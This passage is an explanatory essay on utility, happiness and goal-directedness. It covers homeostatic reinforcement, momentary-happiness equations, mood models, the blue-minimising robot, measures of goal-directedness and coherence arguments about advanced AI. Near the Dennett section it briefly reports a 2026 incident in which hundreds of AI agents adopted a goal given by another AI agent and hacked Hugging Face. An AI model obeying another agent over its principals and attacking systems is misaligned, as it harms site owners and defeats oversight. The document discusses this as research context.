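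Keramati and Gutkin's model better explains the facts that were a problem for Hull's theory. In one experiment, researchers injected rats with alcohol, which lowers their body temperature, every day after a distinctive signal. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Hull's theory can't easily explain why an animal at its ideal temperature would move away from it. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the warming is beneficial over the following hours because it prevents a larger deviation.

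Another experiment separated the reward of drinking from its effect on thirst. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of the other. Only the animals that could taste the water learned to peck the yellow key. Their pecking increased, then declined as their thirst went away. But animals that received water by both routes stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal uses taste and smell to estimate how much a drink will reduce its drive, and learns from this estimate, while the water itself determines when it has had enough.

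This would also explain why the shopper who has read the label still enjoys her diet drink, since its taste leads to an estimate that is far too high.

To explain why people overeat rich food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the reward for palatable food. If the drive is the square of the shortage and each mouthful supplies one unit, a bonus of 4 has the same effect as raising the set point by 2 units. The bonus accounts for overeating, but the reward is then no longer just the reduction in drive, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the animal will stay near its healthy state. The theory also becomes harder to refute if a bonus can be added wherever animals eat too much.

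The body has plausible pathways for a calculation like this. Ghrelin, a hormone whose level reflects hunger, increases both feeding and the activity of dopamine neurons. Leptin and insulin, whose levels reflect stores of fat and carbohydrate, reduce both. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to dopamine responses that depend on both an animal's need for salt and the taste. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their model covers only needs that the body regulates. It does not yet cover the need for novelty or company, so it can't explain shame or grief.

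### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Happiness has no obvious set point in the blood. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat it as an instrument for comparing actions. They assume that the instrument has limited range and precision, as Robson and Samuelson later did, and ask how selection would have designed it.

Suppose a woman can look for fruit in either of two groves. One yields 10 kilograms a day on average and the other 9, but luck typically moves the yield up or down by about 2 kilograms. Her happiness must stay between 0 and 1, and she can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than 0.1. If her happiness rose steadily from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 20 kilograms, the groves would give her an expected happiness of 0.50 and 0.45, and she would often choose the worse one.

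Now suppose that she is completely happy when she gathers at least 9.5 kilograms and completely unhappy otherwise. She would reach this mark on about 60 per cent of days in the better grove and 40 per cent in the other. The difference in expected happiness is now 0.2, which she can notice. Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, an all-or-nothing function like this is the best possible design. They also prove that the best mark approaches the average yield of her best option as she gets better at noticing differences.

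Few people's feelings are all or nothing. Rayo and Becker show in an appendix that if extreme feelings strain the body, the best happiness function is a smooth S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference point.

In either case, the mark has to move with average yields. If a wet year raises the averages to 16 and 15 kilograms, a woman who still compares her harvest with 9.5 will be happy almost every day in both groves, and her happiness won't help her choose between them. She needs a mark near 15.5. Rayo and Becker explain *habituation*, the way people get used to better or worse circumstances, as this kind of adjustment. If yields drift from day to day so that yesterday's harvest is the best forecast of today's, the best mark is yesterday's harvest. Her average happiness will then be the same in rich and poor years, and her happiness on any particular day will depend only on luck.

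They explain comparison with other people in the same way. A drought reduces everyone's harvest, so a small harvest tells the woman little about how well she chose. If she compares her harvest with the average of her neighbours', the effect of the drought cancels out. When a person's own advantages also persist from year to year, the best mark combines the two comparisons:

mark = her last harvest + the change in her neighbours' average.

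Suppose she gathered 10 baskets last year and her neighbours averaged 12. This year she gathers 11 and they average 15. Her mark is 10 + (15 − 12) = 13, so she is unhappy, although she has more fruit than last year. If everyone gathers the same amounts next year, her mark will be 11 + 0 = 11, and she will just reach it. She will have got used to her neighbours' success as well as her own. Getting used to neighbours' success is the model's most distinctive prediction, because most theories of envy include only what the neighbours have now. Rayo and Becker don't test it, and researchers had documented habituation and envy long before the model existed.

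A woman who understood how the mark moves might gather less today so she could enjoy doing better tomorrow. Rayo and Becker find that this could work if her mark depends on what she actually gathered, but not if it depends on what she could have gathered.

Artificial learners provide some support for the design. *The pursuit of happiness* finds that comparing rewards with prior expectations speeds up learning in many kinds of environment. It also notes that the values an agent learns this way can end up far from the objective ones. Equating happiness with utility raises the same difficulty. The woman always prefers more fruit to less, yet 11 baskets make her unhappy one year and satisfied the next.

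### An equation for momentary happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how happiness changes from minute to minute. They gave 26 people £20 each. Each person then lay in a brain scanner and made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results, rating their current happiness after every two or three choices. The participants finished with £28.51 on average but were no happier. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

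Rutledge and colleagues found that the following equation described the ratings better than a range of alternatives:

happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) CR(*j*) + *w*₂ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) EV(*j*) + *w*₃ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) RPE(*j*)

Each sum runs over all trials *j* up to the present trial *t*. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if the person chose that instead. RPE is the *reward prediction error*, the gamble's result minus its expected value. The constant *w*₀ is the person's baseline, and the other weights measure how strongly each kind of event affects her. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of earlier trials.

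The forgetting factor averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the effect of a pound won just now. All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values. Suppose the weight on prediction errors is 5 points per pound and the weight on expected values is 3. A gamble between £2 and nothing has an expected value of £1, so winning it changes a person's happiness by 3 + 5 = 8 points, and getting nothing changes it by 3 − 5 = −2. A gamble between nothing and a loss of £2 has an expected value of −£1, so getting nothing makes the person happier, by −3 + 5 = 2 points.

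High expectations therefore make a person happier while she waits, but they also make the result more likely to disappoint her. Rutledge and colleagues confirmed the first effect in a further experiment in which they hid half of the results. People were happier after choosing a favourable gamble even if they never learned how it turned out. Rayo and Becker's model leaves out the pleasure of looking forward to the harvest, because in it happiness comes only with the harvest itself.

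Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller laboratory experiments and among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones for no money. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 new participants and a preregistered main analysis, and mostly confirmed the original results. Their co-author Agnes Moors doubts that there are distinct emotional mechanisms at all, so a person can accept the equation without accepting the adaptationist account of emotions.

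The equation explains more of the variation in happiness when its weights are fitted separately to each person's own ratings than when they are carried over from another experiment. Fitted individually, it accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings in the scanner experiment. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adds a term for the gradual drift of happiness over time, reports between 64 and 69 per cent in three non-clinical samples and 47 per cent in patients with affective disorders. When Rutledge and colleagues used the weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in their other experiments, the typical figure was only a little above 23 per cent. The equation therefore left out much of what made people happy or unhappy, even in a task that involved little besides gambling.

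### Mood and momentum

A good or bad mood affects how a person feels about things that did not cause it. Someone who has just won a bet, for example, may enjoy her lunch more. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) argue in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that this effect helps people learn. They propose that mood tracks whether recent rewards have been better or worse than expected, and that it makes new rewards seem correspondingly better or worse.

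A forager might learn to expect one basket of fruit from each of many trees. After a wet spring, every tree yields 1.4 baskets. If she learns about each tree separately and corrects half of each error, she will expect 1.2 baskets from a tree after her first visit to it, no matter how many other trees have already yielded more than she expected. This wastes information, because the same wet spring affected all the trees.

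*Navigating Uncertainty* sets out equations for mood that Eldar and Yael Niv used, and a simplified version shows how mood can help. The forager's mood starts at 0, and each visit moves it halfway towards the latest surprise. The first tree surprises her by 0.4, so her mood rises to 0.2. Mood then multiplies the next reward by a constant raised to the power of the mood. If the constant is 2, the second tree's 1.4 baskets seem like

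1.4 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.6.

She now expects 1.3 baskets from the second tree instead of 1.2. By the third tree, her mood is 0.3, the fruit seems like 1.7 baskets, and she expects nearly 1.4 after a single visit, which is almost exactly right. Her mood let her apply what she learned from the earlier trees to the later ones without working out that rain was the cause.

Mood can also help when one change predicts another. If fruit is becoming more plentiful because spring has begun, the increase will probably continue, so a forager whose good mood makes her overrate today's fruit will estimate next week's more accurately. Eldar and colleagues call this kind of trend the momentum of reward. In autumn, a low mood would help her lower her expectations just as quickly. Either mood stops being useful once her expectations have caught up with events.

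If the forager returns to the third tree while she is still in a good mood, she will come to expect nearly 1.6 baskets from it. When it yields 1.4 again, she will be disappointed, her mood will start to fall, and the fruit will start to seem worse than it is. If mood has too strong an effect on how rewards seem, she can cycle between highs and lows even though the trees never change. Eldar and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in bipolar disorder. They also describe how depression could develop in someone who learns less from bad surprises than from good ones, because she will come to expect too much and be repeatedly disappointed.

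The best evidence that mood changes how people value rewards comes from an experiment with slot machines. Participants played one set of machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played another set that paid out equally often. Later they chose between machines from the two sets. Among participants who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who had won on the wheel preferred the machines they played after it, and those who had lost preferred the machines they played before it. If this bias is an adaptation that everyone needs in order to learn efficiently, it should also appear in stable people, though perhaps too weakly for an experiment of this size to detect. In a study of antidepressants, *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood*, the learning model that best fitted people's choices also let mood raise or lower the value of a reward. Both experiments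 are better evidence that the bias exists than that selection favoured it because it speeds up learning.

### One scale or several signals?

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has to choose between going to the berries and going to the pond. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by putting food and water on one scale, a *common currency* of value, and choosing whichever scores higher. Others think behaviour results from competition between partly separate signals, and that the brain need not compute a total.

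Keramati and Gutkin's drive would be a common currency, because it combines every shortage into one number. Hunger suppresses interest in sex, which fits their model but would also fit a brain in which hunger inhibits the circuits for sex. An animal could also follow a fixed list: flee if there is a predator, otherwise drink if very thirsty, otherwise eat. Its choices might be consistent, and an observer could write down an as-if utility function for them, even though the animal never added anything up.

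Brain recordings provide some direct support for a common scale. The monkeys whose dopamine neurons responded in proportion to utility were gambling for juice, so that experiment shows a scale for one good. In the experiment by Rutledge and colleagues, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives signals from dopamine neurons, rose with guaranteed rewards, expected values and prediction errors, and it predicted how happy people would say they were. But only money was at stake, so the brain did not have to convert different goods to a common scale. While people were considering how happy they felt, their ratings matched activity in the right anterior insula rather than the striatum. A statistical test also failed to show that events affected happiness through activity in the striatum.

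The clearest evidence that choice and happiness depend on different quantities comes from Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. Their 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed the prize for each car, which changed at random, but participants had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. They considered both, and usually chose the less likely winner when its prize was large enough to make it the better bet. Their happiness, however, depended on whether their car won and how surprising the result was, while the size of the prize made little difference.

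Past races also affected choices and happiness differently. When the better car changed every 20 races, participants rightly gave more weight to recent races in their choices, but their happiness depended on as many past races as before. It is hard to see how one stored quantity could produce both the choices and the feelings.

Blain and Rutledge suggest that happiness may depend on whatever is useful for learning, which would explain why the random prizes didn't affect it. This idea fits less easily with the earlier gambling experiments, where the screen showed people everything they needed to know. They had nothing to learn, but their happiness still depended on how much money they won.

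Choice could still rely on a common currency even if happiness is separate. The racing experiment can't settle whether it does, because different methods of choosing can lead to the same choices, which is a problem for any model fitted to choices. A model that weighs chance and prize separately and adds the results described people's choices better than one that multiplies each car's prize by its chance of winning, as expected utility theory would suggest. But people could reach the choices that the adding model predicts in two ways. Suppose that chance and prize each have a weight of one half, that car A has a chance of 0.8 and a prize of 0.3, and that car B has a chance of 0.2 and a prize of 0.7. A person might compare the chances, which favour A by 0.6, then compare the prizes, which favour B by 0.4, and find that A is ahead by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 after weighting. Or she might give A a total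 score of 0.55 and B a total score of 0.45, which also puts A ahead by 0.1. The two methods always lead to the same choice, but only the second gives each car an overall value.

Ratings have a similar limitation, because asking people to place their happiness on a single line produces a single number whether or not the brain already had one. A hotel guest can give a stay four stars without having kept a running total. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026) compares five versions of the happiness equation, several of which add terms for inequality between a person and a partner or for the partner's good and bad surprises. Such terms can improve the fit, but they can't show whether envy and the pleasure of winning were on one scale before the person had to answer.

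Differences between people are more informative about whether happiness is a reading of one overall value. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so Wang and colleagues used questionnaires to separate the symptoms specific to each. Across 1,026 non-clinical participants, those with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to prediction errors, and those with more anxiety-specific symptoms reacted more. Neither group of symptoms was clearly related to how strongly people reacted to guaranteed rewards or to the expected value of a gamble. If happiness were a reading of one overall value, a person whose feelings were dulled should react less to all three. However, the effects were small, and the one for anxiety was significant in only one of the three samples taken separately, so this is at best suggestive evidence against a single value.

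The evidence is strongest for scales with a particular purpose, such as comparing amounts of juice or deciding between two bets. It is much weaker for one overall utility that guides every choice and also determines how people feel. Choosing does not obviously require an overall utility. An animal deciding between the pond and the berries needs some way of comparing those two now, but it doesn't need a stored value for each that would also rank them against warmth, safety and the company of its young.

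## What it means to say an agent has a utility function

A single utility function may fit all of an animal's choices even if its brain never puts the pond and the berries on one scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved under what conditions such a function exists. Their theorem is about preferences and is compatible with almost any mechanism, so it does not show that rational agents represent utilities internally, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

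### The theorem

The walker who didn't mind whether she got the café or a 3/4 chance of the lookout (and otherwise the unfenced edge) gave an observer a way to measure her utilities. The measurement works only if her preferences among gambles are orderly, and the theorem states how orderly they have to be. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets it out as follows. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are familiar from simple rankings, and here they apply to gambles as well. The other two are new:

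- *Independence*: if she prefers X to Y, then she prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise to a gamble that gives Y with the same probability and Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough that she prefers it to Y, and another is bad enough that she prefers Y to it.

Independence requires that a walker who prefers the lookout to the café still prefer it when a coin toss might keep her at home whichever she chooses. She would violate continuity if she refused to give up the café for any gamble that carried a chance of falling off the edge, however small.

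The proof uses the axioms to simplify gambles. Continuity, together with completeness and transitivity, guarantees that some chance of the lookout is exactly as good to her as the café, and for this walker it is 3/4. Independence then lets the observer replace the café with that lottery wherever it appears. An even chance of the café or the edge becomes a

1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8

chance of the lookout, and otherwise the edge. Every gamble reduces to some chance of the lookout in this way, and she prefers whichever chance is higher. She would therefore rather have a 0.4 chance of the lookout than the gamble involving the café. The chance of the lookout is the gamble's expected utility.

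The proof doesn't depend on how she decides. She might multiply probabilities in her head, go by a feeling in her stomach, or look up each choice in a table that somebody else wrote. The theorem also doesn't restrict what she cares about, which could be her comfort, her neighbours' health or the number of red cars in Belgium. It adds no requirements beyond the axioms. She is already maximising her expected utility if she satisfies them, and otherwise she has no such function to maximise.

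Economists who treat preferences as dispositions to choose accept this as-if reading. On the realist reading, utilities are mental states that cause choices. An agent can fit either reading without fitting the other. Someone who follows the table satisfies the axioms but has no utilities in the realist sense. A man who stores a value for every outcome, but makes mistakes when multiplying those values by probabilities, has utilities and may violate the independence axiom.

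A realist makes more claims that could turn out to be false. If the walker's brain stores one value for the café, a bad meal there should change all her choices involving the café together, including how far she will walk to it and what risks she will accept to avoid it. In the table, someone could change one entry without changing the others.

### How any behaviour can maximise utility

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 19 degrees and off otherwise. An observer gives it 1 point each time it follows this rule and 0 points each time it doesn't. If the thermostat reads 17, 18 and 20 degrees, "on, on, off" scores 3 points and every other sequence scores 2 or fewer, so the thermostat maximises its utility.

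If a wire breaks and the heating stays off all winter, the observer can award 1 point for every reading at which the heating stays off, and the broken thermostat still maximises its utility perfectly. The observer can do the same for anything by assigning 1 to whatever the agent would do after each possible history and 0 to every alternative. An even simpler method is to give every outcome the same utility, so that every action is equally good. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) observes that modelling something as an agent with a constant utility function makes no false predictions, but also no substantial ones.

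This seems to conflict with the theorem, since the axioms are supposed to exclude some preferences. Consider a man who chooses tea over coffee, cocoa over tea, and coffee over cocoa. No function that assigns one number to each drink fits his choices. But an observer could treat coffee when the alternative is cocoa as a different outcome from coffee when the alternative is tea. Doing this for every drink gives six outcomes, and the cycle disappears. If outcomes include everything that has happened so far, nothing he does can show that he is inconsistent. The axioms therefore rule out observable behavior only once we have decided which outcomes count as the same.

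If any utility function is allowed, the claim that an emotion serves a hidden one is true of every emotion, and equally true of the broken thermostat. Anyone making a claim about fear in particular has to specify the function, or at least the outcomes it ranks, before seeing what the frightened person does.

### The blue-minimising robot

*The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* describes a robot that the blogger Scott Alexander invented. It rolls forward and sweeps its surroundings with a camera. When the blue component of the image exceeds a threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at the corresponding spot, and moves on. Anyone watching would say it is trying to rid the world of blue objects.

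Alexander then puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and repeatedly fires at the hologram, with no effect. If it were trying to reduce the amount of blue, it would destroy the projector. Next he fits its camera with colour-reversing glasses, which make yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the glasses, though they will stop it from shooting blue things, and afterwards it shoots yellow ones. He concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". One could patch the function to refer to whatever currently looks blue and make an exception for holograms, but Alexander regards this as overfitting, like drawing a wiggly curve through every point on a graph.

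He is right about blue objects. One reader noticed that even "blue" was too generous, because white light also has a large blue component, so the robot would fire at a white wall. But readers discussing his essay raised several objections to the broader conclusion that the robot has no goal.

One objection was that a goal doesn't vanish when we find the mechanism behind it. The robot runs a simple program, but people are made of atoms, and we don't conclude that people have no goals. The objector thought the robot was a control system, like a thermostat, which keeps the number of blue objects near zero where it can. Alexander answered that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. A thermostat supports the objection better than the robot does. Somebody who takes it off the wall and warms its sensor will see only a switch that reacts to heat. On the wall, its switching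 changes the temperature it senses next, so it will hold the room steady through a cold night or with a window open. It controls only the temperature at its sensor, though, so a candle beside the sensor will leave the rest of the room cold.

Another reader suggested that the robot minimises its *perception* of blue. This explains the robot's behaviour with the glasses but not with the hologram. The robot could reduce the blue it sees by turning its camera away, leaving the room or shooting the projector, but it does none of these.

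A harder objection came from a reader who described a second robot. This robot models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and dislikes blue cells. It does exactly what the first robot does, including shooting at the hologram, because its model contains no projectors. Yet it has a represented goal and chooses its actions to achieve it. If such a robot is possible, Alexander can't infer from the wasted shots alone that a robot has no goal, because it might be pursuing one with a very poor model of the world. He can say that the first robot has no goal only because he wrote its program.

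*The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* asks what would change if engineers had trained the robot by rewarding it for blasting blue objects. The robot would then seem to be a badly designed blue-minimiser. The training is evidence about the design objective and the robot's selected function, but it could have produced either of the two programs. The essay then imagines a surgical robot that notices that the blue dye usually marks cancer cells, suspects that its reward is only a rough guide to destroying them, and asks its programmers what they meant. This behaviour would be a very different kind of evidence, because the robot would be changing what it shoots in order to keep achieving some other goal.

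Alexander also imagines giving the robot a clever side module that can watch its behavior but can't control the laser. The module might decide that it is on a quest to abolish blue, and feel ashamed when the glasses make the robot shoot yellow things. One reader replied that if such a program took over his own movements, he would think he had lost control of them, not that he had started to care about blue. People with a fear of heights are often in a milder version of this situation. A woman on a glass floor may know that it will hold her and still be unable to step forward. She would be wrong to conclude that, deep down, she must think the glass will break.

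### Dennett's test of usefulness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. We ascribe goals when we take the *intentional stance*, treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. When we take the *physical stance*, we instead predict what it will do from its construction and the laws of physics.

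Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use three of Dennett's examples to compare describing a system by its goal with describing it by its mechanism. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go at a high level, is at the other extreme. A full physical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is six words. The goal description applies even though the network, used on its own, only reacts to the position on the board and doesn't search ahead.

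Goals are preferable both because they are brief and because they predict behavior in new cases. Someone who knows only that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will recapture its queen in a position that has never occurred before. The function that awards 1 point for whatever the program does can't be used to predict this, because nobody can write it down until they know the move. We should also be able to use a goal to predict what happens when an action stops having its usual result. That is why researchers tested whether a rat still presses the lever once it no longer values the food, and why the hologram counts so strongly against the claim about blue objects.

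A useful stance can still leave a lot undetermined. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer can work out one from the other two. We can guess a dog's desires (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations), so if it heads for the kitchen, we can infer that it believes someone has left food there. With a language model, we may be unsure of both the beliefs and the desires.

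People take the intentional stance even without an agreed definition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) finds it increasingly useful for AI agents. Its example is the hacking of the site Hugging Face in July 2026, when hundreds of agents adopted a goal that another AI agent had given them. Saying that the agents were trying to break in was more useful than listing their weights. But the paper adds that a mathematical account would need definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure a system's goals and beliefs, or to show that it has none.

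### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They built a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, and moved a triangle around it along paths they chose. They defined a *device* as something that picks its next move based on what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. About 100 trillion deterministic rules fit this definition. An *agent* takes a shortest path to one of the balloons, except for some proportion of mistakes. They started with equal probabilities that the triangle was a device or an agent, then used Bayes' rule to update them based on its path.

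They measure how surprising each path is on each hypothesis as minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Each point of difference between the two scores multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in favour of the hypothesis with the lower score. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, or odds of more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, it scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent, or about 940 to one in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

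On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. The path scored 64.5 for a device, 92.1 for an agent with a single goal and 30.3 for an agent that can change its mind. Lower scores are better, so an agent that can change its mind was by far the best explanation, but an observer who considered only single goals would have called the triangle a device. Orseau and colleagues assign a low probability to each change of mind, so explaining an erratic path by supposing a new goal at every step would be improbable.

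The result is a subjective probability, because it depends on what the observer knows and which hypotheses she considers. A richer set of devices might have explained some of the paths better. This is a limitation, but it doesn't make the answer arbitrary. Two observers who start with the same hypotheses will get the same odds, and neither would have taken the triangle that ran in circles for an agent.

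### How strongly does a mouse want cheese?

One can ask how well a particular goal predicts what something does, instead of asking whether it is an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) imagine a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the utility function being tested gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

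They first ask what a mouse with this utility function would do at each level of competence, if its behaviour were otherwise as random as possible. The level that best fits this mouse predicts that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this prediction assigns to the mouse's moves is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing at random would score ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the improvement over that, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 leaves goal-directedness unchanged, as it should, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

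A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. The measure detects whether cheese explains the behaviour but doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for cheese. But if the utility function can refer to the mouse's own movements, "going right" predicts its behaviour perfectly and it scores 0.69. This is the same problem as with the broken thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting an observer restrict the function to things in the world that the agent's actions affect, leaving out the actions themselves. They mention penalising complicated functions as another solution. Either way, someone has to decide what to measure, and a mouse that cares about something the experimenter forgot to record will get a misleadingly low score.

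The score also depends on the agent's environment. The blue-minimising robot would score well on "fewer blue objects" in ordinary rooms, but worse the more time it spent with the hologram. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments that change the situation might distinguish true goals from those that only happened to fit.

One of their theorems explains why such experiments matter so much for claims about fitness. Suppose an animal's behaviour affects how many descendants it has only through what it eats, how safe it stays and how often it mates. The theorem implies that its behaviour must then appear at least as directed towards food, safety and mating, taken together, as towards descendants. A biologist could find the behaviour more directed towards descendants only in a situation where it can affect them by some other route, like that of the couple on the pill.

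Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and whether it would chase a replacement or settle for cream cheese. They then add a second mouse, so that what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and show that the calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system.

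An experimenter could answer several of their questions about cheese by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first. Any goals that fit the mouse's behaviour equally well after every possible test would differ only in words, or in something inside the mouse. In practice, the experimenter will stop testing much earlier. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can see everything, can design the environments, and can assume that the agent maximises its utility perfectly and carries the same goal into new settings. People don't satisfy either assumption, and their mistakes are easily confused with their preferences.

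### The hungry shopper

A woman prefers a salad to a pie when she shops after breakfast, but prefers the pie when she shops hungry on the way home from work. There are at least three ways to explain the change, and hunger plays a different role in each. All three are better than concluding that her preferences are inconsistent, as an economist who has only a list of her purchases might.

She may have one utility function that takes hunger as an input. Let *h* be her hunger, from 0 to 1, and suppose the pie is worth 1 + 4*h* to her and the salad 3 + *h*. After breakfast, the pie is worth 1 and the salad 3. At her hungriest, they are worth 5 and 4. The function also implies that she will switch from salad to pie when *h* passes 2/3, a testable prediction. On this account, her preferences never change. Hunger is information about her situation, like rain when she is deciding whether to take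 an umbrella. The theory that reward is a reduction in drive treats a hungry animal this way.

Or she may have two functions, one for when she is hungry and one for when she is full, like the triangle that changed balloons. We could test this by asking her to shop while hungry for a meal that she will eat when full. If she has a single function and knows how full she will be, she should buy the salad, which will be worth 3 to her then, while the pie will be worth 1. If she chooses by her hungry function, she will buy the pie. If she knows this about herself, she may leave home after breakfast with just enough money for a salad, so that she can't buy the pie later. We could keep the single function by letting it rank a later meal by how hungry she is now, but then we would be patching it as Alexander's critics might patch the robot's.

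Or she may have no utility function for food and instead follow a few rules, such as taking whatever smells strongest when her stomach is empty and otherwise buying what she bought last week. The shop could then sell her a salad by pumping the smell of pastry over the salad counter. If the pies have sold out and she knows the smell comes from a machine, she may still drift towards the pie counter, much as the robot fires at the hologram. A shopper who wanted a pie would go somewhere else to buy one.

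The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose shows how easily an observer can misread her. If she shops equally often hungry and full, and the record omits her hunger, no ranking of the two foods predicts her choices better than a coin toss, and she scores 0. With hunger in the record, she scores the maximum of 0.69. (They make the same point about an AI agent that takes an instruction as part of its input, whose behaviour makes sense only if the observer counts the instruction as well.) But this perfect score is easy to get, because a function of hunger and food can fit *any* fixed rule for choosing between a pie and a salad, including the rule about smells if the smell always goes with the pie. The single function is worth using only if the same numbers also predict what she would pay for a pie at different times of day, or how far she would walk for one.

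Real shoppers probably do some of each. Most people can plan a dinner party on an empty stomach, which suggests that they can anticipate what they and others will want later. Most have also bought something they couldn't later explain. Anger and fear raise the same question as hunger. Someone who writes a furious letter and deletes it in the morning may have learned that the insult was trivial, or may just have stopped being angry.

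### Must capable agents come to look like utility maximisers?

Even if the shopper has no utility function now, she may be under pressure to acquire one. A man might prefer tea to coffee, cocoa to tea, and coffee to cocoa, each by enough to pay a penny to switch. If he starts with coffee, a trader can sell him tea for a penny, then cocoa for another, then coffee for a third. He ends up with the drink he started with and threepence less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

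Many people who write about AI safety have generalised the example into what are known as coherence arguments. They say that an agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. A sufficiently capable agent wouldn't do this, they argue, so it will look like an expected utility maximiser. Many of them add that it will pursue goals in the way that makes powerful AI dangerous.

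Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives it a point for each twitch. No trader can exploit it, because it wouldn't pay for anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this and states that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

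The *Comment* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, and her title describes a weaker and more plausible claim than the original. Such a force would not affect the twitching robot, but an agent that already cares about some outcomes has a reason to change its habits if it notices that they waste resources it could use to bring those outcomes about.

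Others have answered Shah by appealing to how agents are produced. Engineers usually train artificial agents by scoring their results on tasks, so training would eliminate an agent that ran in circles, even if running in circles maximised some peculiar function. Natural selection likewise eliminates animals that waste energy. I think this is a good argument, but anyone who makes it accepts Shah's point, because it adds a premise about training and selection that the theorem doesn't contain. We then have to ask what the training or selection rewarded.

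Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. He went through the theorems that people cite and found none that shows an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. *Dutch book* arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The *complete class theorem* concerns both dominated strategies and expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

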